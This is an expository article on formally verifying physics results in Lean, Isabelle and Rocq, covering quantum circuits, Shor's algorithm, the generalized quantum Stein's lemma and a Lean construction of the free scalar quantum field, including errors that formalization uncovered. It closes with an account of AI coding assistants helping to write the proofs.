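Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has uncovered in a research-level physics paper, and draws the "worrying extrapolation" that there may be many more. The argument has some force because Tooby-Smith chose the paper for an early attempt at formalizing research and expected it to be correct, whereas a search for suspicious papers would naturally find errors. Little of the work used AI, so the result also did not depend on a machine searching through thousands of papers.

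One case is very weak evidence of how common such errors are. If physicists had formalized five comparable papers and found a false theorem in one, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with false theorems would run from about 0.5% to 72%. The number of attempts is also unclear, because physicists are less likely to write a separate paper about a formalization when they find no error.

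The 2006 paper is also unusual in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. It is written more carefully and more mathematically than many physics papers, which should make errors rarer. But it claims a complete classification of all potentials, so a single exception on the boundary was enough to make the theorem false. A similar oversight might do no harm in a paper that calculates one quantity for typical parameter values.

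Other formalizations suggest that small flaws are common and serious ones less so. Krippendorf and colleagues cite the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result about telling quantum states apart. Researchers found a gap in its original proof before anyone formalized the corrected one, and the formalization revealed only minor imprecisions. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes the AI-assisted formalization of papers on economics and computation, reports no "fatal" mistakes so far, but several small bugs, unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs. Formalization has also revealed errors in Nielsen and Chuang's standard textbook on quantum computing.

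The Higgs error falls between these categories, since the theorem was false as stated but most of its content still held. Together, the cases make it plausible that many physics papers contain mistakes a proof assistant would expose, but they do not yet show that many of the main conclusions are wrong. A better estimate would require formalizing a random sample of papers and publishing every result, including when no error is found.

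## Quantum circuits and quantum information

Quantum computing is one of the easier parts of physics to formalize. The state of n qubits is a list of 2ⁿ complex numbers, and operations on it are matrices, so the basic theory needs no differential equations or infinite-dimensional spaces. Researchers in the field also state many of their results as theorems. Projects in Isabelle and Rocq began with textbook algorithms. A later Lean project took on a research theorem whose original proof had turned out to have a gap.

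### Qubits, gates and measurement

The state of one qubit is a column of two complex numbers, α and β, with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Physicists write it as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |0⟩ is the column (1, 0) and |1⟩ is (0, 1). A measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the matching state, |0⟩ or |1⟩.

The tensor product ⊗ combines the states of separate qubits. If one qubit has state (a, b) and the other has state (c, d), the pair has state (ac, ad, bc, bd), with one entry for each result 00, 01, 10 and 11. The Bell state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 does not have this form, because ad and bc would have to be zero while ac and bd were nonzero. Qubits in such a state are entangled. Measuring either qubit of a Bell pair gives a random bit, but the two bits always agree.

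A gate is a unitary matrix, a square matrix U with U†U = I. I is the identity matrix, and U† is the transpose of U with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. Unitary matrices preserve the length of a state, so the probabilities still add up to 1. The Hadamard gate H turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The CNOT gate flips the second of two qubits if the first is 1. Applying H to the first qubit of |00⟩ and then CNOT to both qubits produces the Bell state.

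When someone measures a qubit without reporting the result, physicists describe it with a density operator, because a single column cannot. This is a matrix that averages over the possible states according to their probabilities. For the known state H|0⟩, all four entries of the matrix are ½. After an unreported measurement of that state, the matrix has ½ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Both matrices give 0 and 1 equal probability, but a second H turns the first into the matrix for |0⟩ and leaves the other unchanged.

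### Isabelle Marries Dirac

*Isabelle Marries Dirac* (Bordg, Lachnitt and He, 2020) is a library for quantum computing in the Archive of Formal Proofs. It has one locale for states and another for gates. A state of n qubits is a complex matrix with one column, 2ⁿ rows and length 1, and a gate is a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ unitary matrix. Because states are matrices too, applying a gate is ordinary matrix multiplication.

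In *Certified Quantum Computation in Isabelle/HOL*, Bordg and colleagues (2020) prove that unitary matrices are the only square matrices that preserve length, which justifies requiring gates to be unitary. They also prove that the tensor product of two gates is a gate. Their library computes the probability that a particular qubit gives 1 by adding the squared magnitudes of all state-vector entries whose label has a 1 in that position.

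The no-cloning theorem limits which quantum states a single machine can copy. Suppose a unitary matrix U turns |v⟩⊗|s⟩ into |v⟩⊗|v⟩ and |w⟩⊗|s⟩ into |w⟩⊗|w⟩, where |s⟩ is a blank. Let x be the inner product of |v⟩ and |w⟩. The inner product of the two inputs is x, and that of the two outputs is x². Unitary matrices preserve inner products, so x = x², which means the two states are either orthogonal (x = 0), like |0⟩ and |1⟩, or identical (x = 1). No such machine can copy both |0⟩ and H|0⟩, because their inner product is 1/√2. The Isabelle theorem covers only machines with no workspace besides the original and the blank, so it is less general than the usual informal claim.

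Quantum teleportation transfers an unknown state (a, b) from Alice to Bob, who share a Bell pair. Alice applies CNOT and H to the unknown qubit and her half of the pair, measures both, and sends Bob the results as two ordinary bits. For the results 00, 01, 10 and 11, Bob's qubit is in the state (a, b), (b, a), (a, −b) and (−b, a) respectively, and he can restore (a, b) with a gate that depends only on the two bits. The Isabelle theorem covers every initial state and all four results.

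*Formal Verification of Quantum Programs* (2021) describes the library as closer to a mathematical library than to a programming language. Others have built on the library, including Manrique, whose *Quantum Fourier Transform* (2025) formalizes a component of Shor's factoring algorithm.

#### An error in a quantum game

The library also led to the discovery of an error in a 1999 *Physical Review Letters* article by Jens Eisert, Martin Wilkens and Maciej Lewenstein about a quantum version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the classical game, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. A player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the quantum version, the players, Alice and Bob, each apply a gate to one of two entangled qubits, and a measurement decides the scores. The article claimed that Alice has a "miracle move" worth at least 3 points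 against any classical move by Bob.

A classical move is a gate with an angle θ between 0 and π. Bordg and colleagues found that the miracle move gives Alice 3 − 2 sin θ points and Bob (1 + sin θ)/2. If Bob chooses θ = π/2, both get 1, as if both had defected. A later review had repeated the claim, with 3 + 2 sin θ for Alice. That formula cannot be right, because it gives Alice 5 points at θ = π/2. She can get 5 only if Bob gets 0, but his formula gives him 1. Eisert and colleagues acknowledged the error, found a way to restore their conclusion and published an erratum in 2020.

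The quantum game therefore appears to predate the Higgs error, which Tooby-Smith believed to be the first of its kind.

### Deutsch's algorithm as Isabelle checks it

A function f that takes 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1 is constant if f(0) = f(1) and balanced otherwise. An ordinary computer has to evaluate f twice to find out which, while David Deutsch's quantum algorithm needs only one evaluation. *Theory Deutsch*, by Lachnitt and Bordg, contains the complete Isabelle proof that the algorithm works. It represents f by a gate U_f that adds f(x) to the second qubit, modulo 2, when the first qubit is x. The gate's matrix has two 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal, one for each value of x, and zeros elsewhere. The block for x has 1 − f(x) on its diagonal and f(x) in the other two places. If f(x) = 0, this block is the identity matrix, and if f(x) = 1, it flips the second qubit. Because the entries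 are formulas in f(0) and f(1), one proof covers all four functions.

Isabelle first checks that this matrix is unitary. The whole algorithm is then one product of matrices, which acts from right to left:

```
(H ⊗ Id 1) * (Uf * ((H * |zero⟩) ⊗ (H * |one⟩)))
```

`Id 1` leaves the second qubit alone. The proof has a lemma for each stage:

1. The first two Hadamard gates give the state ½(1, −1, 1, −1).
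2. U_f swaps the first two entries if f(0) = 1 and the last two if f(1) = 1. The entries in each pair are opposite, so a swap only changes their signs. The state becomes ½(s₀, −s₀, s₁, −s₁), where s₀ is 1 if f(0) = 0 and −1 if f(0) = 1, and s₁ depends on f(1) in the same way.
3. The last Hadamard gate adds and subtracts the two pairs. The first two entries become ±(s₀ + s₁)/(2√2) and the last two ±(s₀ − s₁)/(2√2).
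4. The probability that the first qubit gives 1 is the sum of the squares of the last two entries, (s₀ − s₁)²/4. This is 0 if f is constant and 1 if f is balanced.

The final theorem, `deutsch_algo_is_correct`, states that f is constant if this probability is 0 and balanced if it is 1. The number of evaluations appears only in a comment, which Isabelle does not check, so a reader has to look at the algorithm's definition to see that U_f occurs in it only once. The theorem would also hold for a simpler circuit that starts with |0⟩ and flips it if f is balanced, but that circuit would be useless because building it requires knowing both values of f in advance.

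The same is true of the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, which extends the problem to functions on 2ⁿ inputs whose outputs are either all the same or half 0 and half 1. With n = 10, an ordinary computer may need 513 evaluations to be certain which kind of function it has, and the quantum algorithm again needs one. Bordg and colleagues prove that the algorithm's answer is correct but do not prove that it is faster. A theorem about the resources an algorithm uses would require the circuit itself to be a formal object, separate from the matrix it produces.

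### Circuit languages in Rocq

Projects in Rocq define a language of circuits and its semantics, a function that assigns each circuit a matrix or an operation on density operators. Users can use the semantics to prove theorems about what a circuit does, while other functions can count its gates or rewrite it.

*QWIRE Practice* (Rand, Paykin and Zdancewic, 2018) describes the Rocq version of one such language, QWIRE. One of its circuits is a coin flip, which prepares a qubit in the state |0⟩, applies the Hadamard gate H and measures the result. QWIRE's semantics represents the qubit's state at each step as a density matrix. This matrix starts with a single 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, has ½ in all four entries after H, and keeps only the two diagonal entries after the measurement. The theorem `flip_toss` states that the circuit produces this final matrix, and its proof takes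 twelve lines.

QWIRE's type checker requires a circuit to use each wire exactly once, so it rejects a circuit that takes in a wire w and outputs the pair (w, w). This rule enforces no-cloning before anyone calculates a matrix. In the 2018 version, Rand and colleagues had not yet proved some lemmas about matrices, or that every circuit turns valid density operators into valid ones. They also struggled to prove properties of particular circuits with more than a few qubits.

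SQIR, a simpler language from an overlapping group, refers to qubits by number. Its semantics uses ordinary matrices for circuits made only of gates, and the more cumbersome density operators for circuits with measurements (*Formal Methods for Quantum Programs*, 2021). In *A Verified Optimizer for Quantum Circuits* (2019), Hietala, Rand and colleagues use SQIR to build VOQC, a compiler, and prove that its optimizations preserve a circuit's meaning. SQIR treats matrices symbolically, so a single proof can cover any number of qubits. For example, a short recursive program puts n qubits into the state (|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2, and its correctness follows by induction on n.

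*Laws of Quantum Programming* (2024) lists further projects in Rocq, including VyZX, which formalizes a graphical notation for circuits. CoqQ also handles programs with loops. It includes a program logic, which is a set of rules for deriving facts about a program from facts about its parts, and a proof that the rules agree with the program's semantics.

### The certified version of Shor's algorithm

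A sufficiently large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to factor large numbers and so break the widely used RSA encryption. Peng, Hietala and colleagues wrote and verified both the quantum and classical parts of the algorithm in about 14,000 lines of code (*A Formally Certified End-to-End Implementation of Shor's Factorization Algorithm*, 2022).

To factor 15, Shor's algorithm picks a random number, say 7. Successive powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, and the remainders then repeat. The order of 7 is 4, because 7⁴ is the first power that leaves a remainder of 1. Half of 4 is 2, so the algorithm uses 7² − 1 = 48 and 7² + 1 = 50, which share the factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15.

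The quantum computer is needed only to find the order r. Its circuit returns a number close to 2^m · k/r, where m sets the precision and k is random. Here m is 8, and the four possible results are 0, 64, 128 and 192. Since 64/256 = 1/4 and 192/256 = 3/4, those two results give the order, 4, as the denominator. The other two reduce to 0 and 1/2, so the run fails. For larger numbers the result is only approximate, and an ordinary computer recovers the fraction using continued fractions.

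The main theorem covers every odd N that is neither a prime nor a power of a prime. Ordinary computers can quickly recognize and deal with the other cases. Let L be log₂N, rounded down. The probability that t runs all fail to find a factor is at most

(1 − 0.0274/L⁴)^t

A second theorem gives an upper bound on the number of gates. For N = 15 the bound is 66,680, and the circuit has about 22,000 gates on 35 qubits.

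The bound on the success rate is weak. For N = 15, it guarantees success in only 0.034% of runs, whereas 43.77% succeeded when Peng and colleagues simulated the circuit. Reaching a 99% chance of success would take about 13,600 runs according to the theorem, but only eight at the simulated rate. For a 2048-bit number, the guaranteed success rate per run is about 1.6 · 10⁻¹⁵. The theorem still establishes that the number of runs needed grows only as a power of the number of digits, which is the main theoretical point. A tighter bound has been proved on paper, but the proof uses number theory that would have been hard to formalize.

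The paper gives the certified bound for N = 15 as 0.17%, which is the formula's value for L = 2, but the correct L is 3. This error does not affect the theorem, because the number was calculated separately from the proof.

#### What the theorem assumes about the hardware

The theorem is about matrices, and it assumes that every gate acts exactly as its matrix specifies, that qubits keep their states between gates, and that measurements follow the textbook probabilities. Real qubits are noisy, so running the algorithm on large numbers requires error correction, which the theorem does not cover.

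The software between Rocq and the machine is also partly unverified. One program converts the circuit to OpenQASM, a standard format for quantum computers. Another translates the classical part into the programming language OCaml and replaces Rocq's exact real numbers with floating-point numbers, which do not obey the same laws. Peng and colleagues tested these steps on small cases with a simulator on a laptop and found no errors.

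Anyone can check a factoring program's answer by multiplication, but the researchers who verified Shor's algorithm give two reasons for proving the program correct. The first is that a failed proof points to the faulty part, whereas a wrong answer does not show where the bug is. The second is that other quantum programs, such as simulations of physical systems, may have answers that no ordinary computer can check efficiently. The second reason is stronger, and it makes Shor's algorithm more valuable as a demonstration of the method than as a program that needed a proof.

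### Matrices and operators in Lean

Quantum information theory concerns what anyone could do with quantum states, by any sequence of operations, so its theorems are mostly about states and their entropies rather than particular circuits. Two Lean libraries cover this theory for finite-dimensional systems. Lean-QuantumInfo, now part of Physlib, represents a state as a matrix:

```
structure MState (d : Type*) [Fintype d] [DecidableEq d] where
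  M : HermitianMat d ℂ
  zero_le : 0 ≤ M
  tr : M.trace = 1
```

The type `d` labels the rows and columns. For one qubit, it could contain "Up" and "Down". `HermitianMat` is the type of matrices that equal their conjugate transpose. The last two fields are proofs that no probability is negative and that the probabilities add up to 1. They have the same role as the proof of positive mass in the first section's `Particle`.

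Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025) explain in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* that they chose matrices because they originally wanted to formalize quantum computing. Circuits need a fixed basis because the usual gates and the probabilities of a circuit's results are defined relative to one. Separate types also catch mistakes, much as typed units do. For example, Lean rejects the sum of an energy operator and a gate, although both are matrices.

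*Lean-Quantum* (Kasaura, Tsukamoto and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a state as an operator on a finite-dimensional space, without choosing a basis. In the usual basis, the matrix of the state H|0⟩ has ½ in every entry. In the basis formed by H|0⟩ and H|1⟩, the same state has a single 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace and eigenvalues are the same in both bases, and so is the entropy, which depends only on the eigenvalues. A theorem about entropy therefore doesn't need a basis, and without one, Mathlib's theorems about operators apply directly. The library also makes the conditions on a state hypotheses of each theorem rather than fields of a structure.

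Matrices are better suited to circuits and operators to theorems about entropy, so it makes sense to have both as long as results proved with one can be used with the other. Theorems in Lean-Quantum apply to every finite-dimensional space, which includes the matrix case.

Its main result is the data processing inequality, which states that no physical operation can make two quantum states easier to tell apart. Kasaura and colleagues prove it for a family of distinguishability measures, replacing part of the standard proof with a new argument that is easier to formalize. They divided the proof into small statements by hand, then used AI to prove them.

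### The generalized quantum Stein's lemma

Suppose a source is supposed to emit pairs of qubits in an entangled state ρ. After collecting n pairs, experimenters test whether they have n copies of ρ or some unentangled state. The test can err by rejecting genuine copies of ρ or by accepting an unentangled state. The experimenters limit the probability of the first error to at most ε, such as 5%, and choose the test that minimizes the probability of the second. The generalized quantum Stein's lemma describes how quickly that minimum probability falls as n grows.

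An example with coins introduces the quantity it uses. To test whether a coin has two heads or is fair, toss it n times and accept "two heads" if every toss is heads. This test never rejects a two-headed coin, and it accepts a fair one with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The exponent per toss, here 1, is the relative entropy D of the first hypothesis with respect to the second. With the hypotheses exchanged, D is infinite, because a single tail proves that the coin does not have two heads. For quantum states the definition is

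D(ρ‖σ) = tr[ρ(log ρ − log σ)]

or infinity if some measurement result is possible for ρ but impossible for σ. The ordinary quantum Stein's lemma states that the second error shrinks roughly as 2^(−nD(ρ‖σ)) when the alternative is n copies of one known state σ.

In the generalized lemma, the alternative can be any state in a set Sₙ, here the unentangled states of n pairs. These may be correlated from pair to pair, and the worst one may be completely different for each n, which makes the theorem much harder. Let βₙ be the probability of the second error for the best test against the worst such state. Then, for every ε strictly between 0 and 1,

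lim −(1/n) log βₙ = lim (1/n) min D(ρ⊗…⊗ρ‖σ)

where the minimum is over all σ in Sₙ. The left side is the rate at which the error shrinks, and the right side is the relative entropy per pair between the n copies of ρ and the nearest unentangled state. The lemma requires each Sₙ to be closed, bounded and convex. Combining states from two of the sets must give a state in the set for the combined system, and S₁ must contain a state that rules out no measurement result.

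For the Bell state, both sides equal 1. The best test checks whether all n pairs are in the Bell state, and an unentangled state passes with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. The nearest unentangled state is an equal mixture of |00⟩ and |11⟩ for each pair, so D is 1.

#### The gap and the new proofs

Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio published a proof of the lemma in 2010. According to Kasaura and colleagues, in 2022 researchers found a logical gap in an early version of another paper that had taken its strategy from the 2010 proof, which led to the discovery of a corresponding gap in that proof. The lemma was then unproved until 2024, when Masahito Hayashi and Hayata Yamasaki proved a stronger version with weaker assumptions, and Ludovico Lami independently proved the lemma under the original assumptions.

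Meiburg and colleagues chose the proof by Hayashi and Yamasaki because Lami's uses infinite-dimensional spaces, which are harder to handle in Mathlib. Their Lean theorem states that both sequences converge to the same number, `rate`. They left out the second half of the 2024 paper, which uses the lemma to derive a "second law" for converting one resource, such as entanglement, into another.

#### What Lean had checked

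By October 2025, Meiburg and colleagues had formalized the argument leading to the lemma, but it still depended on several standard facts that they had stated without proof, using `sorry` or `axiom`:

- the data processing inequality,
- the additivity of relative entropy, and a weak form of continuity for it,
- the continuity of a related family of entropies in its parameter, and
- a counterpart of Pythagoras' theorem for relative entropy.

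They describe the lemma as the most technically demanding theorem in physics with a computer-verified proof. At that stage, however, Lean had verified only that the lemma follows from these facts. The risk of error was small, since the facts are well established and have proofs on paper. But the 2010 proof also looked sound for twelve years, so it was worth proving the facts in Lean too. In July 2026, Lean-Quantum, by Yamasaki and others, supplied the data processing inequality, which it describes as the last missing component. Using the inequality in the proof of the lemma requires translating it from operators to matrices.

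#### What the formalization corrected

The corrections to the 2024 proof were minor, and most were needed to handle infinite values. In one equation, Hayashi and Yamasaki subtracted one relative entropy from another and then cancelled terms. This is not valid if both entropies are infinite, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined. Meiburg and colleagues rearranged the argument to use only sums.

Another step starts with any sequence of states and repeatedly shrinks the gap between two quantities by a fixed factor. This can make a finite gap as small as desired but leaves an infinite gap infinite, so the proof needs a starting sequence with a finite gap. Such a sequence is easy to construct from the lemma's conditions by taking copies of the state in S₁ that gives every result a nonzero probability.

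The library also has to label each state space with its division between the parties, because the space alone doesn't determine whether a state is entangled between them. Two qubits have the same four-dimensional state space whether Alice holds both or she and Bob hold one each, but the Bell state counts as entangled between Alice and Bob only in the second case. The rule for combining systems has to keep track of these labels.

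The most important choice was the definition of relative entropy. The library could have used 0 wherever D is infinite, much as Mathlib often assigns a conventional value to an undefined expression, such as the square root of a negative number. Every value would then have been an ordinary number and the proof would have been easier to write, but the lemma would have been false. Measuring the unentangled state |01⟩ never gives 00 or 11, the only results the Bell state gives, so D is infinite for this pair. With 0 in place of infinity, |01⟩ would count as the nearest unentangled state to the Bell state, and the right side of the lemma would be 0 while the left side was still 1.

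## A quantum field theory built and checked in Lean

The state of each system in the previous section can be written as a finite list of numbers. A field has a value at every point, so a quantum field theory has to handle infinitely many numbers. Particle physicists routinely calculate with such theories, often without a proof that any mathematical object has the properties they rely on. Constructive quantum field theory, which flourished in the 1970s, aims to build these objects and prove that they satisfy a list of axioms. In *Formalization of QFT*, Michael Douglas, Sarah Hoback, Anna Mei and Ron Nissim do this in Lean for the simplest case in four dimensions. This case, the free massive scalar field, describes particles of mass m that have no spin and do not interact.

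### Why the path integral is undefined

A scalar field φ assigns a real number to every point of spacetime. In the path integral, physicists average over all conceivable fields, giving each the weight e^(iS), where the number S is the field's action. This weight oscillates, so they usually replace time with an imaginary time, t = −iτ. The Minkowski expression t² − x² − y² − z² then becomes −(τ² + x² + y² + z²), which treats all four directions alike, and the weight becomes e^(−S), a positive number. The free field's action in this Euclidean spacetime is

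S[φ] = ½ ∫ ((∂φ)² + m²φ²) d⁴x

where (∂φ)² is the sum of the squares of the four derivatives. Fields with large values or sharp changes have a large action and therefore a tiny weight. Physicists write the resulting measure as

dμ[φ] ∝ e^(−S[φ]) ∏ₓ dφ(x)

which looks like a normal distribution in infinitely many variables.

The product ∏ₓ dφ(x) would have to measure volume in the space of fields, as dx dy dz does in ordinary space, but no suitable volume exists. In a space with infinitely many perpendicular directions, a ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many separate balls of radius ¼, one along each direction, centred half a unit from the large ball's centre. If shifting a ball does not change its volume, the small balls all have the same volume. Either the small balls have zero volume or the large ball has infinite volume, and neither gives usable averages.

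One way around this is to keep only the field's values on a grid, which leaves finitely many variables, and then let the grid spacing shrink to zero. Douglas and the others considered this rigorous approach, but proving that the limit exists takes considerable work, and a grid breaks the rotational symmetry that they would later have to prove. They instead construct the measure μ as a whole, without splitting it into a volume and a weight.

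### A measure on distributions

Even with a measure, the field has no definite value at a point. The variance of φ(x) would be proportional to ∫ d⁴p/(p² + m²), which is infinite, but averages of the field over a region have finite variance. The field is therefore treated as a *distribution*, a rule that assigns a number φ(f) to each test function f. Informally, φ(f) is ∫ φ(x)f(x) d⁴x, and f resembles the sensitivity profile of a detector. The Lean code uses Schwartz functions as test functions. These are smooth functions, such as the bell curve, that fall off faster than any inverse power of the distance, as do all their derivatives.

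The variance of φ(f) is C(f, f), where

C(f, g) = ∬ f(x) K(x − y) g(y) d⁴x d⁴y

The covariance K describes how strongly the field's values at two points are correlated. For points a distance r apart, it equals m·K₁(mr)/(4π²r), where K₁ is a Bessel function. It grows like 1/(4π²r²) at short distances and falls off roughly as e^(−mr) at long ones.

A formula for the variances does not yet give a measure. For an ordinary random variable X with a normal distribution, mean 0 and variance σ², the average of e^(itX) is e^(−σ²t²/2), and this function of t determines the whole distribution. The counterpart for fields is the generating functional

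Z(f) = ∫ e^(iφ(f)) dμ(φ) = exp(−½C(f, f))

The right-hand side is explicit. Minlos' theorem supplies the measure that the integral needs. It requires a functional Z with three properties:

- Z(0) = 1.
- Z is continuous.
- Z is positive definite, so Σᵢⱼ cᵢc̄ⱼ Z(fᵢ − fⱼ) ≥ 0 for any test functions fᵢ and complex numbers cᵢ.

If the space of test functions is also *nuclear*, exactly one probability measure on the distributions has Z as its generating functional.

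A simpler random object shows why nuclearity matters. Suppose its coordinates c₀, c₁, c₂, … along infinitely many perpendicular directions are independent normal variables with variance 1. The corresponding functional, exp(−½‖f‖²), has all three properties. But c₀² + c₁² + … is infinite with probability one, so no vector of finite length has these coordinates. A distribution's coordinates can grow, as long as Σ cₙ²/(1 + n)^k is finite for some k. For k = 2, this sum has mean π²/6, so it is finite with probability one, and the random object exists as a distribution.

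### The five axioms

The measure describes a random field in Euclidean spacetime, which is not yet a quantum theory. In 1973 Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader published conditions for returning to real time and recovering a Hilbert space of states, an energy operator and the symmetry of special relativity. They had to add a growth condition in 1975. The Lean project uses a stronger set of axioms, which James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe stated for measures.

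- **OS0 (analyticity):** for any test functions f₁, …, f_N, the function Z(z₁f₁ + … + z_N f_N) is analytic for all complex numbers z₁, …, z_N. Its derivatives at zero give the averages of products such as φ(f₁)φ(f₂), so this axiom guarantees that those averages exist.
- **OS1 (regularity):** |Z(f)| ≤ exp(c(‖f‖₁ + ‖f‖ₚᵖ)) for some c > 0 and some p from 1 to 2, where ‖f‖ₚᵖ is the integral of |f|ᵖ. If p = 2, the correlation between two points must also have a finite integral over any bounded region. This limits how violently the field can fluctuate at short distances.
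- **OS2 (Euclidean invariance):** Z(Ef) = Z(f) for every translation, rotation and reflection E. In real time, rotations that mix time with space become changes between moving observers.
- **OS3 (reflection positivity):** let θ reverse the direction of time. Then Σᵢⱼ cᵢc̄ⱼ Z(fᵢ − θfⱼ) ≥ 0 for any complex numbers cᵢ and any test functions fᵢ that are zero except at positive times. These sums become squared lengths of quantum states, so the axiom rules out negative probabilities.
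- **OS4 (ergodicity):** let T_s shift the field by a time s. For every integrable function A of the field, (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ A(T_sφ) ds approaches ∫ A dμ as t grows. This makes the vacuum unique.

Suppose a coin toss sets the field φ to +1 everywhere or −1 everywhere. This theory has two vacua and violates OS4, because the average of φ over time is +1 or −1, depending on the toss, while its average over all fields is 0.

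The Lean code combines the axioms into one property, `SatisfiesAllOS`. The main theorem for four dimensions states that the free field's measure has this property for every positive mass.

### Checking regularity and reflection positivity

For a real test function, Z(f) lies between 0 and 1, so OS1 has content only for complex ones. Let f = g + ih, with g and h real. The real part of C(f, f) is C(g, g) − C(h, h), and C(g, g) is never negative, so

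|Z(f)| = exp(−½C(g, g) + ½C(h, h)) ≤ exp(½C(h, h))

C(h, h) is the integral of |ĥ(k)|²/(k² + m²), where ĥ is the Fourier transform of h. The denominator is at least m², and the integral of |ĥ|² equals that of h², so C(h, h) ≤ ‖h‖₂²/m². Therefore |Z(f)| ≤ exp(‖h‖₂²/(2m²)), which gives the axiom with p = 2 and c = 1/(2m²). We still need to check that the integral of K is finite near r = 0. There K is about 1/(4π²r²), and a thin four-dimensional shell of radius r has volume 2π²r³ dr. Their product is ½r dr, so the integral is finite.

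Reflection positivity is easiest to see when time is the only dimension. The covariance is then e^(−m|t|)/(2m), which is that of a quantum harmonic oscillator. Reflecting one of two positive times tᵢ and tⱼ puts them tᵢ + tⱼ apart, and e^(−m(tᵢ + tⱼ)) factors into e^(−mtᵢ)e^(−mtⱼ). For real numbers cᵢ, the double sum Σ cᵢcⱼ e^(−m(tᵢ + tⱼ)) therefore equals (Σ cᵢe^(−mtᵢ))², which cannot be negative.

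Many random processes fail this test, including one with covariance e^(−t²). For the times 1 and 2, its reflected covariances form a matrix with e⁻⁴ and e⁻¹⁶ on the diagonal and e⁻⁹ in the other two entries. The determinant, e⁻²⁰ − e⁻¹⁸, is negative, so some choice of coefficients makes the sum negative, and the process is not the Euclidean form of any quantum system.

In four dimensions, each spatial wave vector **k** behaves like an oscillator with frequency ω = √(**k**² + m²). Up to a positive constant,

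C(θf, f) = ∫ (1/ω) |∫ f̂(t, **k**) e^(−ωt) dt|² d³k ≥ 0

where f̂ is the Fourier transform of f in the three spatial directions. The axiom is about Z rather than C, so one more step remains. The formula for Z gives

Z(fᵢ − θfⱼ) = Z(fᵢ) Z(fⱼ) exp(C(fᵢ, θfⱼ))

The inequality for C makes the matrix with entries C(fᵢ, θfⱼ) positive semidefinite. Issai Schur proved that the entrywise product of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. Since the exponential is a sum of powers with positive coefficients, exponentiating each entry keeps the matrix positive semidefinite. The remaining factors Z(fᵢ) and Z(fⱼ) can be absorbed into the coefficients of the quadratic form.

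### What Mathlib had and lacked

Mathlib's contents determined much of the design. The older Wightman axioms describe a quantum field theory directly, through operators on a Hilbert space, but Mathlib did not have enough operator theory for them. Glimm and Jaffe's axioms were a better fit because they make constructing a theory a matter of constructing a measure, and Mathlib covered probability and measure theory well.

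Glimm and Jaffe use test functions that vanish outside a bounded region. The team instead used Schwartz functions, which include all of these, because Mathlib already had them. This made the Lean axioms stronger and OS4 harder to prove. The proof of OS4 requires correlations between two test functions to die away as one is moved into the distant future. Because the tails of Schwartz functions can still overlap, the team needed an extra estimate that is not in Glimm and Jaffe's book. The Lean version of OS4 covers only finite sums of exponentials of the field, but the general statement follows by a standard approximation argument.

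The first release assumed three theorems as axioms: Minlos' theorem, the nuclearity of Schwartz space, and Goursat's theorem, which implies that complex-differentiable functions are analytic. The team had planned from the start to assume Minlos' theorem. They tried to prove the other two but gave up when they saw how long the proofs would be.

The project has since eliminated all three assumptions. Douglas proved Minlos' theorem and nuclearity, building on Rémy Degenne and Peter Pfaffelhuber's formalization of the Kolmogorov extension theorem. That theorem constructs a measure in infinitely many variables from consistent measures in finitely many. Matteo Cipollina independently proved nuclearity and constructed the measure differently. A new proof of OS0 does not need Goursat's theorem. According to the entry *Osterwalder-Schrader Axioms for the Gaussian Free Field* (2026) in Reservoir, Lean's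 package index, the August 2026 version has about 25,500 lines and no added axioms, and it covers every dimension from two upwards.

### The covariance error

Physicists normally define the covariance by the integral

K(x − y) = (2π)⁻⁴ ∫ e^(ik·(x − y))/(k² + m²) d⁴k

and at first the Lean code did the same. Nissim, a mathematician who joined the project later, noticed the problem. The integral converges only *conditionally*, through cancellation between positive and negative parts. Without the cancellation, the contribution from all k up to a size R grows like π²R².

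Mathlib's standard integral assigns 0 to any function whose integral does not converge absolutely. Under that convention, K is zero everywhere, so Z(f) is 1 for every f and the field is zero with probability one. This trivial theory satisfies all five axioms, so Lean could have accepted a valid proof that it is a quantum field theory. The constant 1 is analytic, bounded and symmetric, the sum in OS3 becomes |Σcᵢ|², and both averages in OS4 equal the value of A at the zero field.

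The team fixed this by defining K through the Bessel function K₁(z) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−z cosh u) cosh u du, an integral that converges absolutely and very fast. The same difficulty returned in the proof of reflection positivity, where the textbook argument exchanges the order of integrals that converge only conditionally. To avoid this, the team wrote 1/(k² + m²) as ∫₀^∞ e^(−s(k² + m²)) ds. The factor e^(−sk²) makes the integral over k converge absolutely, so the order of integration can be exchanged. Integrating over s then gives the expected formula.

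The team later checked systematically that its integrals converged absolutely. A separate file tests the definition by proving that the field has positive variance, which the empty theory would not have.

### People and coding assistants

Douglas and Hoback began in July 2025 with an informal outline, which they asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to translate into Lean. The output was poor but suggested definitions they would need. They wrote the basic definitions and the five axioms by hand, and coding assistants did most of the work after that. Claude Code's arrival at the end of September made the biggest difference.

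The team worked backwards from the axioms. When an agent could not prove a lemma, it proposed a simpler one that would suffice, and the team temporarily added this as an axiom so that the agent would keep to the original problem. Some of the proposed lemmas were false, so the team tested numerical examples and had the models criticize each other's conjectures. False proposals became rarer once the team asked for lemmas that were general enough to appear in a textbook and used none of the project's own definitions.

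The agents also tended to abandon difficult proofs and delete what they had written. Sometimes one added lemmas for hours without progress until a person suggested a clearer route, and then it could finish quickly. By December 2025 proofs were no longer the main difficulty. Definitions needed more human attention, because a model could treat an unfamiliar object like a familiar one and the code would still compile. Physicists can make the same mistake, as the covariance error shows, since the faulty formula was the one they had always used.

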